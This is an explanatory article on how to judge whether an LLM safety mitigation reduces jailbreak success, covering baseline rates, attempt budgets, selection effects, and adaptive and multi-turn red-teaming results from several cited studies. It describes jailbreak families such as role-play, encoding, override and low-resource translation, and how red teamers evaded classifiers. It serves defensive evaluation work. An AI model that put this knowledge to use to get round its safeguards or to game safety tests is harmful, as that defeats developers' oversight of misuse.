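# Judging whether a safety mitigation works when the jailbreak success rate without it is poorly known

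## Why the measured effect of a mitigation depends on the baseline

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Some jailbreaks place the request inside a story or a role; others encode it, or tell the model that its rules no longer apply. A mitigation is any measure for lowering the rate at which jailbreaks succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists measures a hypothetical developer might combine: training the model to refuse, classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily retraining against newly reported jailbreaks. Developers combine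 measures because each one has weaknesses. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth, and warns that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

Much of the evidence about mitigations comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to learn how it fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists red teaming, tests on existing sets of requests, and automated attacks among the kinds of evidence that developers should gather about their safeguards. A single successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but testers need a success rate to find out whether a mitigation has made jailbreaks rarer.

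They get one by collecting a set of harmful requests, running an attack on each, and passing the responses to a judge: a person, a classifier or another language model that decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge finds a success within a stated number of attempts, the attempt budget K. In the notation of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, with the symbols put into words:

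ASR = (requests with at least one judged success in K attempts) / (all requests tested)

The unit here is the request, not the attempt, so a request that gets through on the ninth of ten tries counts once, the same as one that gets through on the first.

### Two rates and an invented case

Judging whether a mitigation works means comparing two attack success rates for the same system: the baseline rate, p₀, without the mitigation under test, and the mitigated rate, p₁, with it.

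In this literature, "baseline" also commonly means the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests in plain wording, without a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses this meaning when it compares eight models' responses to plainly worded harmful requests with their responses to the same requests wrapped in a jailbreak. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This increase of 7.57 points measures what the attacks added. It doesn't measure the effect of a mitigation, because the models' safeguards stayed the same throughout.

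In an invented example, testers draw harmful requests from one pool and make one attempt at each. Six of 20 requests succeed without the mitigation and 20 of 200 succeed with it, so the estimated baseline rate is 30% and the estimated mitigated rate is 10%. The test is unpaired, meaning that the testers do not compare results for the same request on both versions of the system.

The lopsided sample sizes are plausible. Maple and colleagues had 24 plain requests for each category of harm, and they describe this baseline as the smallest sample in their procedure.

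### Three ways to state the effect

The absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁, here 20 percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline rate, (p₀ − p₁)/p₀, here 67%. The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates, the odds being the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

The odds of a successful jailbreak are 1 to 9 with the mitigation and 3 to 7 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.26. A ratio of 1 would mean the mitigation had no effect.

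Medical researchers have argued for decades over which measure of a treatment's effect to report. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses data on a blood pressure treatment that multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6, a relative reduction of 40%, in two groups of patients. In the group with a baseline risk of 2 in 10, doctors had to treat 13 people to prevent one stroke. In the group with a baseline risk of 15 in 1,000, they had to treat 167. The paper also cites studies in which physicians' readiness to treat depended on the scale used to report the result. The absolute effect of a mitigation also depends on the baseline. A relative reduction of 67% prevents 20 successful attacks per 100 requests if the baseline rate is 30%, and 2 per 100 if it is 3%.

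All three measures contain p₀, so an error in the baseline affects each of them, though not equally. The table keeps the mitigated rate at 10% and varies the true baseline rate.

| True baseline rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points | 0% | 1.00 |
| 12% | 2 points | 17% | 0.81 |
| 15% | 5 points | 33% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 10 points | 50% | 0.44 |
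| 30% | 20 points | 67% | 0.26 |
| 54% | 44 points | 81% | 0.09 |

Each percentage point of error in the baseline (p₀) changes the absolute reduction by one point. It changes the relative reduction by roughly p₁/p₀² points, where p₁ is the mitigated rate, so the relative reduction is fairly stable when the baseline is high and very sensitive to error when the baseline is close to the mitigated rate. With a mitigated rate of 10%, one point of error changes the relative reduction by about 1.1 points when the baseline is near 30% and by about 4.4 points when it is near 15%. Correcting an overestimated baseline can therefore lower the relative reduction much more than correcting an underestimated one can raise it. If the baseline was estimated at 30% but is really 54%, the relative reduction rises by 15 points. If it is really 12%, which is a smaller error, the relative reduction falls by 50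 points.

For the odds ratio, the proportional change is roughly the error divided by p₀(1 − p₀), or about 5% per point near a baseline of 30% and 8% near 15%. Statisticians sometimes prefer this measure because the baseline does not limit its range. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) gives the example of a baseline of 0.5, where the difference between the rates can only lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and their ratio between 0 and 2, while the odds ratio can take any value from zero upwards. This is useful when comparing mitigations across systems with different baselines, since no mitigation can take 20 points off a rate of 10%. However, an error in the baseline still distorts the odds ratio, as the last column of the table shows.

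Only the mitigated rate stays the same when the baseline estimate changes. The baseline hardly matters for deciding whether a mitigated rate of 10% is low enough for release, but it does matter for judging whether the mitigation caused the low rate and whether its benefits justify its drawbacks.

### What the two rates are supposed to estimate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to define "the true baseline rate", using a distinction from statistics. An estimate is the number a test produces, while an estimand is the true quantity that number is meant to estimate. The paper takes the clinical trial as its model. Suppose 65% of trial patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know the survival rates for patients outside the trial, and the two percentages are only evidence about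 those rates.

For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by a success criterion for what counts as a harmful response, a distribution from which the tested requests are sampled, and the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and number of attempts. When this definition is applied to a mitigation, the baseline estimand α₀ is the probability that the unmitigated system, attacked under those conditions with a request drawn from that distribution, gives a response that meets the criterion. The mitigated estimand α₁ is the same probability for the system with the mitigation. The absolute reduction to be estimated is α₀ − α₁. In the invented case, 6/20 and 20/200 are estimates of α₀ and α₁.

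Leaving any of the three unspecified can change the measured success rate a great deal. For example, the success criterion made a large difference when Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% when the judge checked only for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the three models, they found that 31 of 50 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

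The choice of requests can distort a success rate just as easily. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" requests from an earlier benchmark by Chu and colleagues, which had counted compliance with them as a breach of OpenAI's usage policy. They found that compliance would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. A success rate measured on such a set counts some harmless answers as successful jailbreaks.

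Bengio and colleagues report that attackers using prompt injection, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. That rate applies to ten tries, and success rates also depend on the choice of attack. In tests by Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while attacks based on encoding, direct override or small perturbations did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, within each of two attack families, the best single setting failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. A developer who patches against the reported setting may leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

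### Comparable estimands and valid measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates support a conclusion if the quantities they are meant to measure (their estimands) are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. They call the first requirement conceptual coherence.

Two success rates aren't comparable if they are measured differently, just as two-year survival on a new drug isn't comparable with three-year survival on an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its own method had 392 chances per request to produce a successful response, while the rival had only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%.

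An ineffective mitigation can appear to work if testers allow fewer attempts on the mitigated system than on the unmitigated one. Suppose that every request has a 10% chance of success per attempt, with or without the mitigation. If testers allow ten independent attempts on the unmitigated system, they will find a success rate of about 65%. If they then allow one attempt on the mitigated system, they will find a rate of about 10% and can report a relative reduction of 85%.

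A test is valid to the extent that it measures the quantity as defined, which requires that the sampled requests represent the intended distribution and that the judge agree with the success criterion. Running the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee validity. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a case in which developers have added a benchmark to the training data of a system's newer version without the evaluators' knowledge. Similarly, if a refusal-trained model has seen the test requests, its rate on them is weak evidence of its rate on others. A judge that makes different mistakes on the two systems' outputs can also produce a gap in measured rates when the estimands are equal. An identical procedure is not always necessary, either. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French to measure the same thing in both languages.

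Suppose that in the invented case the conditions match, the requests are a fair sample, and the judge never errs. The estimates are still uncertain because of chance in which requests were drawn. Exact 95% binomial confidence intervals run from about 12% to 54% for the baseline rate and from about 6% to 15% for the mitigated rate. Taken separately, these intervals are compatible with anything from no reduction (both rates at 13%, for example) to a relative reduction of almost 90% (from 54% to 6%). A joint analysis can narrow this range, since both rates would have to be well away from their estimates at once to reach its extremes. Most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, whose interval is more than four times as wide as the other. One fewer success among the 20 baseline requests would lower the relative reduction from 67% to 60%, whereas one more success among the 200 mitigated requests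 would lower it to 65%.

A baseline can be poorly known for four reasons. Testers may have run too few tests. They may have measured the wrong thing, by running a system that differs from the deployed one in more than the mitigation, or by using attacks that do not suit the comparison. The judge may have miscounted. Or the baseline may come from another source, such as another team's paper, and Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates that the inventors of an attack had published. Only the shortage of tests is reflected in the confidence interval. The other three problems can leave the baseline far from α₀ even when the sample is large and the interval is narrow.

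## Choosing the unmitigated system and the attacks to test

To measure a baseline rate, testers first have to decide which system counts as unmitigated and which attacks to run on it. A deployed chatbot usually has several safeguards, so they could remove only the newest one or all of them. They could use published jailbreaks, prompts that worked on an earlier version, or new attacks written for the test. These decisions can matter more than the number of tests. In two Anthropic evaluations of the same kind of safeguard, the baseline rate was 14% in one and 86% in the other.

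### Three candidate baselines

One candidate for the unmitigated system is a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to answer every request. The success rate of attacks on it shows how much harmful help an attacker could get without safeguards, so comparing it with the deployed system's rate measures the combined effect of all the safeguards. Developers need this comparison when they argue that a whole system is safe enough to release, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the newest safeguard.

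To measure what a new mitigation adds to existing safeguards, testers need the refusal-trained model without that mitigation. If the mitigation is a classifier, they switch it off and change nothing else. If it is a round of extra refusal training, they run the model as it was before that round. The result depends on what the existing safeguards already catch. A classifier that blocks the same attacks as the refusal training will add almost nothing, even if it would have stopped most of those attacks alone.

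The third candidate is the same system's rate on plain requests, which helps measure what an attack adds but is a poor substitute for a baseline rate under attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that eight models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of plainly worded requests about violent crime and to 16.67% of the attacked versions. A mitigation that brought the attacked rate down to 5% would have cut it by 70%, but a tester who compared that 5% with the plain rate would conclude that the mitigation had tripled the rate of unsafe responses. The plain rate for a category is also a poor guide to its rate under attack. Across the benchmark's eleven categories of harm, the plain rates ran from 1.56% to 20.31%, while the attacked rates stayed between 14.78% and 22.66%.

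Whichever baseline testers choose, the two systems should differ only in the safeguards whose effect they want to measure. A small difference in configuration can change the attack success rate as much as a mitigation does. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco on 15 closed models, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. In multi-turn conversations, attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. A tester who left reasoning off for the baseline and on for the mitigated system would measure a 51% relative reduction in attack success even if the mitigation did nothing.

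### Two baselines for Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. The researchers trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026, but the original evaluations are still useful because they used very different attacks.

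In one evaluation, researchers invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that 183 actively took part. They later ran a random 10% of the red teamers' prompts on versions of the model with different safeguards. A response counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as a typical helpful-only answer.

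The other evaluation used improved classifiers, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ten questions about chemical weapons. This time the researchers assembled the attacks themselves, using known techniques, new ones they had found and transformations of the text. They discarded every attack that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The final test set contained 5,681 attacks that used techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' training data.

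| System | Random sample of red-team prompts | Attacks that had worked on a helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | not reported |
| Refusal-trained model | about 14% | 86% |
| Refusal-trained model with input classifier | 2% | not reported |
| Refusal-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% | under 5% |

The 16% rate for a model with no safeguards looks odd. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to red teamers changing the meaning of questions to get them past the classifiers. A question reworded until it looks innocent often gets an innocent answer, even from a model that refuses nothing. About 84% of the red-team prompts failed even without safeguards, so they could not show the effect of any safeguard, yet they counted in the denominator of every rate. The filter in the other evaluation removed such prompts before the test began.

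Most of the difference between the baselines disappears when attacks that fail even on the helpful-only model are excluded. Dividing the refusal-trained model's 14% by the helpful-only model's 16% gives 88%, close to the 86% on the filtered attacks. Dividing 0.5% by the same 16% gives about 3%, consistent with "under 5%". This is only a rough check, since the evaluations used different models, questions and success criteria, and a prompt can fail on the helpful-only model but succeed on the refusal-trained one by chance. Still, it suggests that the refusal-trained model was about equally vulnerable in both evaluations to attacks that could work at all.

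Attacks that could not have succeeded even without safeguards shrink the baseline rate and the mitigated rate in the same proportion, so they leave the relative reduction unchanged. The relative reduction was 96% on the red-team prompts and at least 94% on the filtered attacks. The absolute reduction was 13.5 points on the red-team prompts and at least 81 points on the filtered attacks. Anyone who quotes an absolute reduction therefore needs to say how many of the attacks could have succeeded without safeguards.

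The fall from 14% to 0.5% was measured on prompts from people trying to beat the classifiers. Those prompts were a demanding test of the guarded system but a weaker test of the unguarded model, because the red teamers had spent their effort on evading classifiers that it did not have. People attacking the unguarded model directly would probably have succeeded more than 14% of the time. The 0.5% is also a share of prompts, not of requests, and a determined attacker sends many prompts. The most successful red teamer got fully detailed answers to as many as six of the ten questions.

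The fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% is evidence that the classifiers stop most attacks of a broadly familiar type that get past refusal training. It is weaker evidence that they would stop attackers who study the classifiers and adapt, although the test set included some attacks designed to get around them.

The drop from 16% to 14% doesn't measure the whole value of refusal training, because the prompts came from people attacking a stronger safeguard and hardly tested whether the model refuses harmful requests made in plain words. The output classifier, the last step in the table, lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, but the most it could have removed was the 2% that the input classifier had missed.

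### Requests that are not harmful

Dud attacks fail on every system, but harmless requests can inflate the success rate, because a system without safeguards answers them all and a judge may count each answer as a successful jailbreak. A high success rate on plain requests, sent without any jailbreak, is a warning sign that some of them may be harmless. In Chu and colleagues' benchmark of 160 requests in 16 categories, plain requests succeeded at rates from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B. For some categories, including adult content, the rates were between 0.8 and 0.94.

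Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to check whether those models were really so unsafe. The adult-content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult website subscriptions work. Answering these questions would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading, so the high rates partly reflected the choice of requests.

Including harmless requests in the test set can make a good mitigation look less effective than a bad one. Suppose 40 of 100 test requests are harmless and 60 are harmful. The unmitigated system answers all 40 harmless requests and 12 of the harmful ones, and the judge counts every answer as a successful jailbreak, so the baseline rate is 52%. A mitigation that blocks 9 of the 12 harmful answers and nothing else lowers the rate to 43%, a relative reduction of only 17%, although it stopped 75% of the harmful answers.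 A mitigation that blocks 30 harmless answers and no harmful ones lowers the rate to 22%, a relative reduction of 58%, although it made the system no safer.

Statistical analysis cannot correct this afterwards unless someone labels the requests, so it is easier to screen them at the start. To choose requests for the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts through 12 models. They kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, and preferred those that most models had handled safely. They reasoned that two unsafe responses show that a request can lead to harm, while safe responses from most models show that those models recognise a harmful aim. Two reviewers then chose 24 requests for each of the eleven categories, 264 in all, looking for a clear harmful purpose.

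### Pairing, and systems that looked safer under attack

Maple and colleagues sent each of the 264 requests to eight open-weight systems, both in plain words and inside jailbreaks, and their results cover eleven attacks. Each system received the same requests in both forms, so a difference between the rates with and without a jailbreak cannot come from one set of requests being more harmful than the other. Testers can pair a mitigation study the same way by sending the same attacked requests to the system with and without the mitigation.

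The overall rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, mostly because of the three smaller systems (up to 31 billion parameters), whose rates rose by about 21 points on average. The average change for the five larger systems was therefore close to zero. Three of the five (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

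Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why a jailbreak would make a model safer. The system may have failed to understand the disguised request and given a useless reply. The judge may have failed to decode a harmful answer. Or the system may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form, whatever the content. Their results do not show which is right.

Each possibility could also distort a test of a mitigation. A new model that is worse at following convoluted instructions will have a lower jailbreak success rate for reasons unrelated to safety, and the rate may rise again when the developer improves the model. Running the attacks on a helpful-only version would reveal this, because that version would also fail to follow the instructions. A mitigation that reacts to the form of known jailbreaks will do well against them but may not stop a plain harmful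 request or one in a new disguise. Testers can check for this by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. If the system refuses those too, it is probably responding to the disguise. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety results alongside measures of capability, because a system can be perfectly safe by doing nothing.

### Attacks chosen because they once succeeded

Many developers keep a collection of jailbreaks that have worked and test each new mitigation against it. This can make a mitigation appear to help when it does nothing. A model's answers vary between runs, so some attacks enter the collection by luck and may fail when rerun, even without the mitigation. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again.

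Suppose a pool contains 1,000 attack prompts, of which 100 are strong and succeed on 55% of tries, and 900 are weak and succeed on 5%. Running each prompt once gives about 100 successes, 55 from strong prompts and 45 from weak ones, for a pool success rate of 10%. The testers save the 100 successful prompts and run them again on the same system. About 30 of the strong prompts and 2 of the weak ones succeed again, so the number of successes falls from 100 to about 32 even though the system hasn't changed. If the testers had installed a useless mitigation between the two runs, they could have reported a relative reduction of about two-thirds.

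A fresh run on the unmitigated system does not help if the two systems face different prompts. Suppose the testers use 20 saved prompts for the baseline and 200 prompts from the whole pool for the mitigated system. Even if the mitigation did nothing, they should expect six or seven successes out of 20 on the baseline and 20 out of 200 on the mitigated system, which is almost exactly the result in the invented case. Different prompts cannot explain the result in that case, because the requests for both systems came from one pool, but a reader who knew only the fractions 6/20 and 20/200 could not rule that explanation out.

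Evaluators can correct this by rerunning the saved prompts on both systems and not counting the successes that got them into the collection. In the example, both rates would then be about 32%, and the false improvement would disappear.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, noticed the problem when they tried to reuse jailbreak prompts. A prompt that had succeeded against a model worked again in only 5 of 10 repeats, although the attack method's published success rate was 80%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 80% is the share of requests that succeeded on a different model. They then tested four attack methods on five open-weight models, and counted a success only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This requirement lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge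 they compared. For one method, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

The researchers traced the whole fall in success rate to randomness in the judge. When they set the judge to give the same verdict on the same response every time, ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. A lucky success can therefore come from the judge as well as from the model. The result also implies that the repeats did not capture variation in the models' own answers, which would add to the fall when testers rerun a prompt from scratch. Prompts admitted to the collection only after ten successes in a row had success rates 12 to 30 points higher in later tests than prompts admitted after one. Some of the comparisons used only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

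This kind of selection also affects the results for the filtered attacks in the Constitutional Classifiers study. Each attack had succeeded once on a helpful-only model, some presumably by luck. A second run on that model would probably have given a success rate below 100%, so the 14% of attacks that failed on the refusal-trained model may overstate what refusal training stopped. The comparison between 86% and under 5% does not have this problem, because both rates come from new runs after the filtering.

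The MLCommons requests may show a mild selection effect. The screening favoured requests that drew exactly two unsafe responses from 12 models, or about 17%, and the share fell to 11.08% when the eight benchmark systems received the chosen requests in plain words. Luck in the screening would produce such a fall, but so would a safer group of systems. Maple and colleagues picked the most successful attack settings using about 15 development requests, which they sensibly kept out of the benchmark. One of the three models used for this was also among the eight systems tested, and they warn that its measured increase in unsafe responses under attack may be too large.

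### Replaying old attacks on a new system

Running the saved attacks on both systems removes luck from the comparison but still gives the new system an advantage. People developed the attacks by probing the old system until they found its weak points, and nobody has yet probed the new one. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which attackers develop on the system they are attacking, from transfer attacks, which they develop on another system. A replay compares the success rate of direct attacks on the old system with that of transfer attacks on the new one, so the two rates estimate different quantities.

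How much this matters depends on how closely an attack fits the system it came from. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested 36 settings of one attack that encodes requests, each on the same 100 requests. On Mistral-7B, the mean success rate across all settings was about 16%, and the best setting reached 81%. That setting succeeded on only 1% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, where another setting reached 17% and 43% of requests succeeded under at least one of the 36 settings. A tester who replayed only the best attack from Mistral-7B would have badly underestimated the risk to Llama-3.1-8B. A system before and after a mitigation will usually have more in common than these two models do, but a mitigation can also change which setting works best.

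The paper proposes two figures to report alongside the best rate. One is the gap between the best and mean rates, divided by the best rate, which is 0.80 for Mistral-7B. The other is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds, which is 100% for Mistral-7B. Testers can compare all three figures with and without the mitigation. If the best rate falls sharply but the share of requests vulnerable to at least one setting hardly changes, the mitigation has blocked only one version of the attack.

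A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the success rate was 2% with a fixed set of attacks and 96% with adaptive ones. Attacks on the most resistant of four detectors succeeded 71% of the time. Human red teamers, recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, succeeded in every scenario they faced.

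These rates describe attackers with a lot of computing power and many attempts, and Nasr and colleagues caution against using them to rank the defences. They also accept that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a high adaptive rate limits how large the mitigation's effect can be, even when the baseline is poorly known. Because no baseline rate can exceed 100%, a mitigated rate of 96% means an absolute reduction of at most 4 percentage points. If the adaptive rate were 30%, testers would have to attack the undefended system with the same effort to learn the size of the reduction.

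Attackers should therefore get a fair chance at each system. In the following invented example, one team develops attacks on the unmitigated system, and an equally skilled team spends the same time on the mitigated system. The testers then run both sets of attacks on both systems.

| Where the team developed the attacks | Success on the unmitigated system | Success on the mitigated system |
|---|---|---|
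| Unmitigated system | 30% | 3% |
| Mitigated system | 12% | 10% |

Replaying the old attacks gives a relative reduction of 90%, while using only the attacks developed on the mitigated system gives 17%. Comparing 30% with 10% gives a reduction of 67%, which is the mitigation's effect against attackers who adapt to whichever system they face. The red-team prompts in the Constitutional Classifiers study belong in the bottom row because participants developed them on the guarded system. Sharma and colleagues also ran those prompts on their improved classifiers and found an even lower success rate, but they note that nobody had targeted the improved version and the result may not be representative.

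### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Testers also have to decide whether an attacker gets one message or a whole conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had human red teamers hold conversations with defended models. Automated, single-turn attacks on these defences had reported success rates in the single digits, but the human red teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The study both allowed more turns and replaced programs with people, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

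In Cisco's more recent comparison, Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, and the multi-turn rate was not always the higher one.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
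|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

No fixed conversion from single-turn to multi-turn rates would work for all four models. If a tester measured Nova 2 Lite's baseline with single-turn attacks and then tested a mitigation with multi-turn attacks, they would find a relative reduction of 77% even if the mitigation had no effect. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same mistake would make an ineffective mitigation appear to make the model easier to jailbreak.

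The choice also limits how large an effect a mitigation can show. GPT-5.4 had a single-turn jailbreak success rate of 2.74%, so no mitigation could lower it by more than 2.74 percentage points, and testers would need a large sample to detect even that. Its multi-turn rate of 24.68% allows a larger reduction and is more relevant if attackers are expected to keep trying after a refusal.

These rates describe Cisco's own collection of prompts, which its researchers assembled partly from prompts with high success rates, so they don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different material, so the gap between a model's two rates reflects the content of the attacks as well as the number of turns. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies add to finished products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier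 AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Measuring the reduction would require running the same attacks on the same models with the guardrails in place.

### A procedure for choosing systems and attacks

1. Write down the claim before choosing anything. "The classifier lowers the success of multi-turn attacks on requests about chemical weapons" calls for the refusal-trained model without the classifier as the baseline. "Our safeguards together prevent most misuse" calls for a helpful-only model.

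2. Build the unmitigated system by removing only the safeguards named in the claim. Record the model version, system instructions, reasoning setting and remaining filters for both systems. An outside tester who cannot switch the mitigation off should report the mitigated rate alone.

3. Draw the requests at random from a stated pool. Have people check each one against the success criterion, and send the plain versions to the unmitigated system. Read the requests that it answers, and remove the harmless ones before looking at any results from the mitigated system.

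4. Set aside some requests for developing attacks and choosing their settings, and use the rest only for measurement.

5. Give equally skilled attackers the same time, information and access on each system. If there is only enough money to develop attacks on one, choose the mitigated system. The measured reduction will then probably be too small, which is a safer error than overstating it.

6. Run the attacks on a helpful-only model if one is available, and report the share that fail. Keep the failures in the results, or remove them from both systems' results and say so.

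7. Run every final attack afresh on both systems, with the same attempt budget and the same judge. Do not count any success from the development stage. In the invented case, this would mean sending the same requests to both systems instead of 20 to one and 200 to the other.

8. Put a set of harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks and run those on both systems too. If the mitigated system refuses many more of them, part of the measured reduction probably comes from blocking the form of the jailbreak and not the harmful content.

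## Deciding how many requests and attempts to run

Testing more requests makes the estimated success rate more precise. The rate itself rises with the number of attempts per request, K, because a request counts as a success if any of its attempts gets through.

### How the attempt budget changes the comparison

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All K attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

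success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

In the invented case, p is 30% without the mitigation and 10% with it. At ten attempts per request, the formula gives 97% without the mitigation and 65% with it. At fifty, it gives nearly 100% and 99.5%. The relative reduction falls from 67% at one attempt to 33% at ten and 0.5% at fifty. The absolute reduction rises from 20 points at one attempt to 42 at five, then falls to half a point at fifty.

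The mitigation still slows attackers down, since under this formula they need about 3.4 times as many attempts on the mitigated system to reach any given success rate (the logarithm of 0.7 divided by the logarithm of 0.9). This matters if repeated attempts are difficult, for example because the developer bans accounts that send suspicious prompts, but much less if an attacker can run thousands of attempts on a downloaded model unnoticed.

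Testers should therefore choose K to suit the attackers they are worried about, fix it before the test, and use the same value for both systems. If they are worried about both casual and persistent attackers, they can report the reduction at two or three values of K.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed. In practice, some succeed almost every time and others almost never, so repeated attempts add little. If 30% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 30% no matter how many attempts each request gets.

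The table compares requests of equal difficulty with an intermediate case, in which the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b, with a mean of a/(a + b). The unequal columns use a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 without the mitigation, and a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 with it, which keeps the average one-attempt success rates at 30% and 10%.

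| Attempts per request | Equal difficulty: baseline and mitigated rates | Relative reduction | Unequal difficulty: baseline and mitigated rates | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% and 10% | 67% | 30% and 10% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% and 41% | 51% | 53% and 21% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% and 65% | 33% | 62% and 26% | 58% |
| 50 | nearly 100% and 99.5% | 0.5% | 76% and 37% | 52% |

For a given average one-attempt rate, the rate over more attempts is always highest when all requests are equally difficult. Results of 6 out of 20 and 20 out of 200, with one attempt per request, fit every column equally well, so they cannot show what the reduction would be at ten attempts. A mitigation could even raise the ten-attempt rate. Suppose the unmitigated system always answers 30% of requests and never answers the others, while the mitigated system has a 10% chance of answering any request on each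 attempt. The one-attempt rate falls from 30% to 10%, but the ten-attempt rate rises from 30% to 65%.

Testers need at least two attempts on each request to learn how much requests differ in how often attempts succeed. The overall share of attempts that a defence stops is a poor guide to this variation. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and another that stopped 95.6%. Yet with 100 attempts per request, the attacker got through the first defence on 12 of 100 requests and the second on 10 of 100.

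### Repetition without a jailbreak

The comparison of 392 chances with a single one, described earlier, led Chouldechova and colleagues to ask how much of a high success rate comes from repetition alone. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings for word choice, and collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, which makes word choice more random as it increases.

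This happened because, at higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a small chance per attempt can become a probable success. A mitigation test that uses different temperatures on the two systems could therefore show a large effect at 49 attempts but none at one attempt.

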